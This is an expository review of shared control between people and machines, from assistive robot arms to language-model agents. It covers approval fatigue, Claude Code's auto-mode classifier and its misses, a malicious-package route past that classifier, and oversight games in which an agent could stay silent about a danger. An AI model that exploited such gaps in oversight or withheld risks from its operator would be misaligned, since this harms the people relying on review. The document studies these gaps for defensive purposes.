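The theory's "well-chosen" decoder therefore depends on an accurate model of the user, including how they learn. Madduri notes that the guarantee holds only if users meet the model's statistical assumptions. The guarantee also has to hold over time, and De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, describes stability over long use as a considerable challenge because both the device and the user's body change. Her simulations favour letting the interface adapt as well. Madduri describes De Santis's approach as one in which the decoder follows the user's lead.

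A fixed decoder suits a user whose signals are steady and who can practise, but an adaptive one is hard to avoid if electrodes shift or a disease progresses. A designer can also combine the two approaches by letting the decoder adapt during initial calibration and then freezing it, so the user has something stable to learn.

### A limit on how wrong assistance can go

Some systems are designed only to keep mistakes within bounds. SARI (Shared Autonomy across Repeated Interaction) is an algorithm for assistive robot arms. It compares what the user is doing with tasks they have done before, helps if it recognizes the task, and returns control if its confidence is low. Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), who designed SARI, prove that its error is "uniformly ultimately bounded", meaning that after a finite time it stays below a fixed limit.

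Suppose a user's steering halves the distance to the cup at every step, and mistaken assistance adds at most 2 cm. The distance then eventually stays within

$$\frac{2}{1-0.5} = 4 \text{ cm}.$$

A bound like this holds only if the user's steering keeps reducing the error and the assistance can add only a limited amount to it. If the user relies on the arm and steers less carefully, so that each step removes only a tenth of the distance, the bound in this example grows to 20 cm. A bounded error can still be too large, since 4 cm is enough to miss the handle of a cup.

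### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy for two-learner instability has a drawback, which the two-gain model makes easy to see. Suppose both learning rates are 1.2 and both gains are close to 1, or close to their new resting point if there is an effort penalty:

| Remedy | Each round multiplies the error by | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.4 | The error grows |
| Reduce the machine's rate to 0.2 | −0.4 | The machine is slow to help if the user isn't learning |
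| Take turns learning | 0.04, after one turn each | The user has to stop adjusting during the machine's turn |
| Effort penalty of 0.25 | −0.8 at most | The movement covers only 75% of the distance |
| Machine that predicts the user's next correction | 0.04 | The error grows if the prediction is wrong |

Slower updates have the most direct experimental support, from the muscle interface. They are also the easiest to apply, because the designer controls how fast the machine updates. But the right speed depends on the user's learning rate, which Madduri's team couldn't estimate beforehand. The team tried only three speeds in pilot tests and found no significant difference between the slower two.

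Taking turns looks better in the model because each learner responds to what the other has already done. In practice, only the machine can pause its learning, since people can't stop learning on request. Madduri's decoder stayed fixed for about 18 seconds at a time. Longer pauses would give the user more time to adjust but would also leave a bad decoder in place for longer.

Effort penalties keep the gains from drifting apart, and they don't depend on timing. But they also change the pair's objective, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up and whose effort to penalize more.

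Predicting the partner's action is the most powerful remedy but also the most fragile. In the example, the user is about to correct 120% of the error, so the machine expects a small overshoot and makes a small adjustment in the opposite direction. If the user is then distracted and makes no correction, that adjustment increases the error by 24%.

*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* tests a machine that continually estimates its partner's goal and effort. Ten people tracked a target with its help, actively for one minute and passively for another. Each person and the machine settled into stable strategies. The machine's estimate of how much people cared about accuracy took up to about 15 seconds to level off when they became active, and fell rapidly when they became passive. Such an estimate can follow someone who tires over several minutes,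 but would lag behind someone who changes their mind halfway through a reach.

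## Can each party tell what the other is doing and why?

A machine can estimate what its user wants without showing the user that estimate. Someone who shares control of a robot arm needs to know who is in control, what the arm will do next, and what it learned from the last correction. A light on the joystick might show that the arm is moving automatically, but not which of two cups it is reaching for. And if the user pulls the arm away from the right-hand cup, they can't see whether the arm has learned to prefer the left cup or to avoid the laptop behind the right one.

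In the studies that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, the most common evaluation tool was a workload questionnaire. Other common measures were tracking error, effort, success and completion time. None of these directly measures whether the user understood the machine.

### Who is in control?

Mode confusion means acting on a mistaken belief about what an automatic system is controlling. It contributed to a crash in San Francisco on 6 July 2013, when a Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing and three passengers died. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary of the official US investigation, the plane was too high, and the pilot selected an autopilot mode to bring it down faster. Because the plane was below the altitude set in the autopilot, that mode made it climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which switched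 the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode that doesn't control speed.

None of the three crew members monitoring the approach noticed the change. At about 200 feet they realized the plane was too low and too slow, but they didn't try to climb away until it was below 100 feet, when it could no longer do so. The pilot told investigators he had thought the autothrottle was "always working", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*.

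According to AOPA, a pilots' association, the investigators found that the aircraft and its systems had behaved as designed. The pilot had unintentionally switched off one automatic system by overriding another. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's documentation and the airline's training had described these complex systems inadequately, which made such an error more likely. But it also blamed fatigue, poor supervision and the crew's delay in abandoning the landing, so a clearer display might not have prevented the crash.

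With blending, the machine may have a continually changing weight instead of a mode that can be displayed. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested whether people notice differences in this weight. Twenty-four participants guided a robot arm to a can in five pairs of attempts, without knowing how much weight the machine had. After each pair, they judged which attempt had involved more assistance, or whether the two were equal. Most noticed a difference of 0.2 in the weight, but at 0.1 most thought the assistance was equal.

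Whether a user can notice a change in the machine's weight also depends on how much the two commands differ. Suppose the machine's command points 30 degrees to the left of the user's, at the same speed. Raising the machine's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 turns the executed command by only about 3 degrees. If both commands point the same way, changing the weight has no visible effect.

The participants felt less in control as the machine's weight increased. They felt more in control on attempts with longer, less efficient paths (a correlation of 0.52), partly because a lower machine weight leads to both. In a second experiment, they could set the weight with a dial and see its value on a screen. They left it unchanged throughout two-thirds of the attempts, possibly because using the dial took too much attention. So displaying the weight and letting people adjust it doesn't ensure that they will use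 either the display or the dial.

### Whose mistake was it?

Suppose a gripper moves at the average of the speeds commanded by the user and the machine, and knocks over a cup if it moves sideways faster than 0.5. If one commands 0.9 and the other 0.3, the gripper moves at 0.6 and knocks over the cup, whichever of them gave the higher command.

A log of both commands distinguishes these cases but, as with blended corrections, doesn't show what the user would have done alone. *Control Without Control* (2026), which studies assistive robots that respond to implicit cues, suggests that users may compensate for an unresponsive robot by adjusting their own actions, which adds to their work. People can also become less careful with assistance. In *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019), participants who hadn't been told how the assistance worked deliberately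 operated at the edge of safety to test it. They were much more cautious without it, so a log from the assisted sessions could make a careful person look reckless.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) argues that a person's causal responsibility depends on how the system is configured and how reliable it is. The model is meant to calculate each party's share, but people judge responsibility differently. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) reports that people tend to assign more responsibility to another person than to themselves in the same situation.

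People also blame a machine less when a human shares control with it. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), the machine's average blame rating was 75.6 for a fully autonomous car, but 59.5 or 48.5 for a shared-control car, depending on the machine's role. In one set of comparisons, the behaviour was identical and only the kind of driver differed, so blame is a poor guide to what each party contributed.

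### Predictable and legible motion

Users also need to anticipate what the arm will do next. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that observers expect efficient movement. If a path has cost $C$, such as its length, its predictability is $e^{-C}$. For legibility, they use Bayes' rule to estimate which goal an observer would infer from the path so far. If we consider only the cheapest route to each goal, this gives

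$$P(G \mid \text{path from } S \text{ to } Q) \propto P(G)\,e^{V_G(S)-V_G(Q)},$$

where $S$ is the start, $Q$ is the current position, and $V_G$ is the cost of the cheapest route from a position to goal $G$. A movement is therefore evidence for a goal if it brings the gripper closer to that goal than to the others.

Suppose two cups stand side by side, 10 cm apart, 40 cm in front of the gripper, and the cost is the path length in centimetres. The arm is reaching for the left cup. It can go straight there, or swing out to a point 8 cm left of centre before turning towards the cup:

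| Path | Probability of left cup after 10 cm forward | After 20 cm forward | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60% | 77% | 40.3 cm |
| Exaggerated | 79% | 97% | 41.8 cm |

The exaggerated path reveals the chosen cup much earlier and is only 1.5 cm longer. But it is less than a quarter as predictable under the same model. Someone who already knew the arm was going to the left cup might wonder why it was swinging out so far.

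Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction with 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. People inferred the goal sooner and more accurately from the legible movements, and the predictable ones matched their expectations better overall. Both effects were small, and for HERB, the direct movement wasn't more predictable. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, each described a different path. One thought its large hand would have to avoid the other object. A robot can't match its users' expectations just by moving efficiently, because users may have different ideas of what is efficient for a robot.

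Exaggerating a movement can also make its goal less clear. If the goal is the middle cup of three in a row, swinging to either side makes it less obvious, so the direct path is the most legible. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) reports that people became confused and less confident about the goal when the movement departed too far from what they expected.

### Showing the machine's guess

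In shared control, legible motion shows the machine's guess about the user's goal. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, built a system that scores each possible action $a$ by

$$L(a) = \log \pi_H(a \mid s,\hat g) - \max_{g \ne \hat g}\log \pi_H(a \mid s,g),$$

where $\hat g$ is the goal the machine thinks most likely and $\pi_H$ is its model of how a user with a given goal would act. If a user who wanted the left cup would make a movement with probability 0.3, and one who wanted the right cup with probability 0.1, the movement scores $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. A movement that is equally likely for both cups scores 0. The machine picks the action with the best combination of legibility and progress towards the goal, and blends it with the user's command.

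Twenty people used a simulated version with two targets close together. Halfway through each attempt, the system paused and asked which target it had inferred. With ordinary assistance, participants answered correctly 54% of the time, which is close to chance. They were correct 96% of the time at a medium legibility setting and 99% at a high one. But some found the high setting too assertive, and they rated collaboration no better than at the medium setting.

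Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion reduced their joystick input by 27%, but each attempt took 12% longer. This study measured effort and satisfaction but not understanding, because the real arm didn't pause for questions about its guess.

Neither study tested the case where the machine is confident and wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that legible assistance could then make the error more obvious but also harder to resist. In their system, the machine takes full control when the user lets go of the joystick. A user who lets go because the arm seems to be doing the right thing might notice a mistake too late. A better test would deliberately make the machine guess wrong and measure how quickly people take over and how well they recover.

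A display can provide similar information without changing the motion. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) had 27 people wear augmented-reality headsets while sharing control of a robot arm. One group saw a sphere around the object the machine predicted they wanted. A second group saw the sphere and images of the gripper along its planned path, and a third saw neither. Only the group that saw the path rated the robot as significantly more predictable than the group without visualizations. This group also left the controls alone for a larger share of each movement. Perceived usability did not differ significantly.

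Seeing only the target wasn't enough, perhaps because an arm sometimes has to move away from an object before grasping it. But people might also leave the controls alone if the display made them trust a bad plan, so leaving them alone doesn't prove understanding.

How people read a machine's motion also matters for the machine's learning, because their corrections become its training data. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), how legibility affects the quality of that feedback is still largely an open question.

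### From a takeover to a readable rule

A robot that has learned from a correction usually can't show what it learned. After ordinary fine-tuning, the lesson is spread across millions of network weights. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, instead turn corrections into short programs that a person can read, while the VLA itself stays frozen. Their method works as follows:

1. A person takes over from the VLA, demonstrates a correction and hands back control. They describe in their own words what went wrong, and label the type of correction.
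2. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, picks out the relevant objects or parts, such as a mug and the edge of a coffee machine. Other software tracks each of them as a set of points in space.
3. The model proposes an explanation in the form of a cost, together with a condition for when the cost applies.
4. The method tests the explanation against the recorded corrections. If it fails, the model revises it.
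5. When the condition applies in a later attempt and the score is above a threshold, the VLA proposes several short movements. The method predicts the results and executes the movement with the lowest cost.

The cost has the form

$$C = C_{\text{gate}}\,(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\,C_{\text{task}}).$$

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures the fault, the task term measures how far the robot is from finishing, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Suppose the rule is "keep the mug upright near the plate", and the VLA proposes three movements:

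| Movement | Tilt | Distance left to plate | Cost with $\lambda=1$ | Cost with $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25° | 2 cm | 27 | 29 |
| B | 12° | 3 cm | 15 | 18 |
| C | 4° | 10 cm | 14 | 24 |

With $\lambda = 1$ the robot chooses C, which keeps the mug nearly upright but makes little progress. With $\lambda = 2$ it chooses B. The gate is 0 away from the plate, so the rule has no effect there.

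### How strict are the tests?

One test requires the average score to be higher just before the takeover than during the correction, and higher than after the robot regains control, if that period was recorded. This rules out explanations that the person's own actions contradict. But if the person both straightened and lifted the mug, "keep it upright" and "keep it high" can both pass. The spoken description is then needed to determine which rule the person meant, unless another correction separates the two.

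The other test requires the score to exceed the threshold at some point before each takeover. The threshold is the lowest score recorded in the periods before takeovers while the gate was on. If the mug tilted by 10, 20 and 30 degrees before the only takeover, the threshold is 10 and the rule passes. Almost any rule that was active before every takeover would pass. A threshold this low could also make the robot intervene when a slight tilt is harmless. If the model runs out of attempts to revise a rule, the method keeps the last version even though it failed.

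### How well the rules transfer

Bahety and colleagues tested OopsieRecover on three simulated tasks, with five to eight corrections per task. Fine-tuning the VLA on the same corrections helped when the scene was the same as during a correction, but not when the objects were in new positions or the scene was new. OopsieRecover did significantly better in both cases.

The method reached 84% success on a simulated coffee-mug task after eight corrections, while fine-tuning reached 28%. The paper is inconsistent about whether fine-tuning used the same number of corrections or three times as many. The simulated results are probably optimistic, because the method predicted the effect of each movement with the simulator's own physics.

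On three real tasks, the robot completed an average of 61.0% of the stages, compared with 35.1% with the next-best method. Each test had 20 attempts. When the objects were in new positions in a familiar scene, the difference from the uncorrected vision-language-action (VLA) model wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers also tested a rule for avoiding a coffee machine's steam handle, which the robot had learned from one correction. They steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and each time the rule detected the danger and prevented the collision. But a rule that works only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all ten. Because the robot was in danger every time, the test couldn't reveal false alarms.

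The method can't directly represent contact forces or hidden properties, such as how slippery a cup is. It can also fail if it loses track of an object, mispredicts a movement, or has no good movement to choose from. Bahety and colleagues sometimes add simple movements along the main axes to the VLA's proposals, but this doesn't guarantee that any of the options will be good.

### What one sentence can fix

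Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, tried an even simpler correction. A person watches a video of a failure and writes something like "down, more, 0.0–0.5 s". A language model converts this into a direction, a size and a time window, and software adds a short push to the frozen VLA's actions. The software applies the same push in later attempts at the task.

The researchers first sorted the failures of two VLAs on unfamiliar instructions into four types. In about half of the failing instructions, the robot misunderstood the task, usually by misreading a phrase such as "the middle bowl". In about a quarter, it picked the wrong object, and in 5% to 7% it abandoned a task with several steps. In the remaining 22% to 23%, it had the right target and plan but moved too far, too little or with the wrong force. A person can correct these movement errors by pushing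 the robot, but a push can't convey that the person meant a different bowl.

In simulation, retrying with the correction recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. The researchers didn't compare this with retrying without it, so some of these recoveries may have been luck. On a real arm whose base they had moved, the correction raised success from 10 in 30 to 30 in 30 in each of two tests with a familiar object, and from 2 in 30 to 24 in 30 with a new object. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed every time, with or without the correction. A vision-language model that watched the simulated failures and wrote its own corrections recovered none of them, which suggests that the person's judgement of size and timing mattered.

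A correction applied at a fixed time can also do harm. On a task of putting a mug in a microwave, Kwon and colleagues replayed the correction in all 50 attempts, not just the failed ones. It rescued 5 of 9 failures but ruined 8 of 41 successes. OopsieRecover's gate is meant to prevent this by applying the correction only when the scene shows that it is needed. One advantage of the push, though, is that it can produce a movement the VLA would never have proposed.

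Kwon and colleagues say that "nothing is learned", because the software only replays what the person wrote. OopsieRecover keeps something that applies to new scenes, but stores it outside the VLA, in a program that must recognize when to act.

### Does the explanation change the behaviour?

The program must in one sense reflect how the robot chooses its movements, because the robot runs it. If an engineer deletes the rule about the steam handle, the robot stops using that rule to choose movements. This connects the explanation to the behavior more closely than when a system acts first and a language model then writes a plausible reason. Kwon and colleagues' push also acts directly on the robot.

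The program that runs may not match the words a user reads. A rule called "keep the mug upright" might actually measure the height of the rim, which would give the right answer in most scenes but the wrong one with a taller mug. Some of the improvement could also come from generating several movements and looking ahead, whatever the rule. In Bahety and colleagues' comparison, another steering method that used only the task description did poorly, which suggests that the corrections matter. But the paper doesn't report results with the spoken description, the demonstrated movement and the gate each removed separately, so it doesn't show which of them made the difference.

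Researchers could test how much a person's words influence the rule a robot learns by keeping the demonstration the same and changing the description. If the robot learns the same rule from "keep it away from the laptop" as from "keep it low", the words had little influence. Researchers could also leave the gate permanently on, or test the rule in a scene where the two descriptions call for different movements, such as a table with no laptop.

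Neither study tested whether the rule helps the user. Researchers could show some users the real rule and others a plausible false one, then ask both groups what the arm will do in new scenes. They could also measure how soon users take over when the rule is about to fail, and how often they interrupt when it isn't.

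## How do people share control with language-model agents?

A language-model agent works by calling tools, for example to run commands, edit files or click on web pages. Most of these actions can't be blended, since there is nothing useful halfway between deleting a file and keeping it. People and agents therefore share control mainly by gating, in which the agent proposes an action and either that action or the user's choice goes ahead. Users can often read the proposal before anything happens, which is rarely possible with a robot arm's next movement, though this helps only if they do read it.

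### Plans, approvals and takeovers

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system that combines several ways of sharing control. Suppose an employee asks it to book tomorrow's shuttle to work. The agent first writes a plan as a list of steps in plain English and waits for the employee to edit or accept it. While the agent works, the employee can pause it, pick a different seat in the same browser and let it continue. The agent can also hand the employee a step, such as entering payment details, and it asks for approval before confirming the booking.

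The developers decide in advance which kinds of action need approval. Uploading a file always needs it and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might open a menu or buy a ticket, so a language model judges each case. Under a separate rule, the agent should consult the user only if the task is unclear or if it is stuck after trying other options. Mozannar and colleagues settled on this rule by using the system informally, because they had no data on when to interrupt users.

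*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user acts directly in the agent's workspace. Both depend on how the system handles actions already under way. If a user presses "stop" while an agent is renaming 500 files, the system could stop at once, finish the current file or undo the whole operation, and the user needs to know which of these it will do.

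People can also edit an agent's output while it is still working. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) examines this arrangement. These edits are ambiguous, like a push on a robot arm. Someone who rewrites a heading may want the agent to use the new style everywhere, continue as before, or leave that part of the document alone.

### How much does a little help improve the results?

Mozannar and colleagues measured the value of a user's help by running Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching the web, doing calculations and reading files. Another language model simulated the user. It commented on the plan, helped when the agent requested it, and supplied an answer if the agent failed to give one.

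The agent answered 30.3% of the questions correctly when it worked alone. It reached 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model. It reached 51.9% with one that ran on the same model but could read a human-written solution plan for each question, although the agent asked for help on only 10% of the questions.

These results don't show that brief advice was enough, because the simulated user with the solution plans also supplied the final answer to 18% of the questions. Those plans often contained the correct answer, so the supplied answers could in principle account for most of the gain of 21.6 percentage points. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the gain may differ for current agents. Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in without being asked. But real users can also give bad advice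 or fail to notice the agent's request.

The researchers also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour, with three tasks running at once. Participants often edited the plan to add their preferences, and some were frustrated when the agent ignored later changes. They wanted to approve payments and emails, but half of them thought adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval. One participant noticed the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

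Several participants wanted to go back to a completed step, change it and continue from there. *Task-State Governance* (2026) tests an interface with checkpoints for this purpose. Its 37 participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 on average with the checkpoints and 4.63 without them. The median time to intervene was about 20 seconds longer with checkpoints, but the difference was not statistically significant.

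### When do users take over?

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent that they could pause and override. On ten standard tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the person took 1.6. On tasks that participants chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. (The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, which doesn't fit these averages. They imply about 500.)

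People stepped in to correct errors, to add preferences they hadn't mentioned, and to get past obstacles such as drop-down menus. Some didn't realize they cared about the brand of toothpaste until the agent picked the wrong one. An intervention can therefore give the agent new information about the goal even if its action was reasonable for the original request.

Participants also differed in how they intervened. Some rarely did. Others stepped in late and finished the task themselves, alternated with the agent throughout, or made brief corrections and handed control back. The researchers trained language models to predict interventions, including versions adapted to these styles. They report that training improved prediction accuracy by 61.4% to 63.4% over untrained models, and that users rated an agent with such a predictor 36.8% more useful.

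Predictions of this kind are hard to score. People intervened at only about one step in eight, so a model that always predicts "no intervention" is right almost 88% of the time. Guo and colleagues therefore add a timing score,

$$\frac{\sigma\big(c-0.2\sum_i d_i^2\big)}{\sigma(1)}, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $c$ is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at the right step and 0 otherwise, and $d_i$ is how many steps too early each false alarm comes. A perfect prediction scores 1. But a model that never predicts an intervention scores 0.68, while one that catches the intervention after a false alarm three steps earlier scores only 0.42. The score therefore favours silence over an early warning, which may suit an impatient user but not someone whose agent is about to send an email.

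### What do approval rates show?

Much larger datasets come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, by default it asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Users could also approve everything in advance or interrupt the agent while it worked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

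Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch the agent and step in when necessary. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks. If their turns are also twice as long, interrupting 9% of them means slightly fewer interruptions per minute than interrupting 5% of the shorter turns. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the start from those who give up after ten.

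People can interrupt an agent for reasons other than safety. When Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help. The agent also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Control therefore passes in both directions, though Anthropic acknowledges that these findings don't show whether the agent asks at the right moments.

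Approval rates are hard to interpret because they don't show which requests people reject. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A careful reviewer who rejects every dangerous command and 2.9% of the harmless ones would approve about 97% of commands. So would a careless reviewer who rejects 3% of commands at random, but that reviewer would stop only about 3% of the dangerous ones.

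To tell such reviewers apart, researchers need to know which commands are dangerous. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop fits the "approval fatigue" described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

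Auto mode replaces most requests for approval with a classifier that checks each action and blocks those it considers risky. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so adding a human check of every command would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026.

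This is strong evidence that routine approval can fail as a safeguard, but the failure rate may differ elsewhere. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also doesn't report the classifier's false-alarm rate on the same test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every bad command. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval doesn't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% and asks for more independent confirmation. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from following a software package's instructions to install a second, malicious package.

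Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference may not be due to the mode, because users chose their own mode and the safety systems may not flag both kinds of session equally often.

People scrutinize some requests more than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan contains choices that users have opinions about, and they review it once, whereas permission requests can come up dozens of times. But a plan that looks fine can still lead to a dangerous command later, so reviewing plans doesn't replace checking individual actions.

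### The Oversight Game

If people can't review everything, an agent has to learn when a review is worthwhile. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the off-switch game to a series of decisions. At each step, a fixed policy proposes an action. A separate layer of the agent chooses whether to "play", which carries out the proposal, or to "ask". At the same time, the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee":

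| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | The proposal goes ahead | The proposal goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The proposal goes ahead | The human can approve it, replace it or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, a review happens only if the agent asks for one and the human chooses to oversee. The human cannot override an agent that acts without asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to model situations in which forced intervention is impossible or too expensive. The human has less power than users of Claude Code or Magentic-UI, who can interrupt at any time, and safety depends entirely on whether the agent asks.

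The first theorem assumes that the game is a potential game, like Madduri's model of a user and a decoder. Each side's expected total reward then splits into a shared part and a private part that its own choices can't change:

$$V_{\text{agent}} = \Phi(\pi_A,\pi_H) + U_{\text{agent}}(\pi_H), \qquad V_{\text{human}} = \Phi(\pi_A,\pi_H) + U_{\text{human}}(\pi_A).$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the agent's rule for playing or asking, $\pi_H$ is the human's rule for trusting or overseeing, and $\Phi$ is the shared potential. Overman and Bayati also assume that the human's private term never decreases when the agent asks less often. Under these assumptions, if switching from asking to playing in some state benefits the agent, it can't harm the human.

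To prove this, suppose the switch raises the agent's value by 2. The whole increase must come from $\Phi$, because the agent's private part depends only on the human's rule, which hasn't changed. The human's value therefore also rises by 2, plus any change in the human's private part, which by assumption isn't negative. The result can fail if the human's private part falls. For example, if being asked keeps a manager informed about a project, and this is worth 3 to the manager, the same switch leaves the manager worse off by 1.

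The result depends mostly on these assumptions. They rule out the case people worry about, in which an agent gains from autonomy at the human's expense. Overman and Bayati treat them as specifications for a designer to meet, most simply by giving both sides the same reward. Any change that benefits the agent then benefits the human by definition. This guarantee is useful for training the layer that decides when to ask, but it does not cover an agent whose real objective differs from the reward it was given.

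The second theorem uses such a shared reward, which subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If some pair of rules for the agent and the human is always safe, then one such pair has the lowest expected oversight penalty, and neither side can reduce this penalty alone without making the pair unsafe.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent and the human will find this pair of rules. Suppose a proposal is certain to be unsafe, the penalty for harm is 50, and asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 0.1, as in one of the paper's simulations. If the agent plays and the human trusts, they get −50. If only one of them changes, they get −50.1, because the review still doesn't happen. If both change and the review prevents the harm, they get −0.2. Never asking and never overseeing is therefore also an equilibrium, but a much worse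 one. With these numbers it's easy to escape, because the agent does better by asking once the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time. It would be harder if asking carried a larger penalty or reviews seldom worked.

Overman and Bayati then tested the idea on 144 simulated tool-use tasks derived from ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky situations for AI assistants. In one task, a user wants to give guests access to a smart lock but leaves unclear which guests and for how long. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters learned to play the game, one as the agent and one as the human. The copies shared a reward but were updated separately. They trained on 114 of the tasks and were tested on the other 30.

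| | Agent asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky states | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe states | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The average test reward rose from around −20 to 8.4 over ten training runs, so two models can learn to coordinate without communicating, at least when the tasks contain clear points of risk. But a model played the human's role, and it doesn't get tired or approve requests without reading them, as a person might. In these tasks, a review at a risky state also always leads to a safe next step. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, they would approve the other 86.4% even if the agent asked every time.

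### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

In the Oversight Game, both sides have the same information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) instead considers a case where only the agent knows whether its proposal is dangerous and only the human knows how much they care about each outcome.

Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. If the shelf is sound, the grasp is worth 430 to the operator. If a bracket is broken, it's worth −840. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is broken, but the operator only knows that such grasps are dangerous 30% of the time. Without further information, the operator expects

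$$0.7\times 430 + 0.3\times(-840) = 49.$$

Since this is positive, the operator would let the grasp go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls.

If both sides understood that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, the question itself would be a warning. The operator would stop the grasp and avoid the loss of 840. The robot thinks there's a 50% chance that it has this kind of operator rather than one who would want the grasp anyway. Averaged over both kinds and over safe and dangerous shelves, the rule is worth

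$$0.3\times(0.5\times 840-100)=96$$

more than never asking.

Routine requests weaken this signal. In Tong's example, the operator should stop the grasp if the probability of danger is above about 34%. Suppose only 1% of proposals are dangerous, and the agent always asks about those. A question then raises the probability above 34% only if the agent asks about fewer than 2% of the safe proposals. Coding agents that ask before every command far exceed that limit, so users have little reason to treat a request as a warning. Tong therefore suggests designing interfaces so that questions are credible, or rare enough to be informative.

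The operator can also learn from experience and begin to oversee once a few fallen loads have raised their estimate of the danger above 34%. Or the robot can keep asking when it finds a danger. The operator ignores the first question, but it makes them more careful next time. Tong's results are purely theoretical and assume that the robot and the operator want the same outcome. An agent with other aims could stay silent about the bracket, and the operator couldn't tell.

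### Learning from edits, ratings and conversations

An agent can learn from its users without any change to the model. After a task, Magentic-UI can give a language model the full record, including the user's messages, and have the model write a plan for similar tasks. Users can read, edit and delete these plans. Like OopsieRecover's rules for robots, the plans are stored outside the network, where people can inspect them.

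Developers can instead change the model itself by training it on users' feedback. If a user rewrites an agent's draft, the developer can treat the edited version as preferred to the original. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates the draft but doesn't supply an alternative. Conversations provide weaker evidence. For example, a user may repeat a request because the answer missed the point. All of these signals are ambiguous, since a user may accept a poor draft because they're in a hurry, or rewrite a good one after changing their mind.

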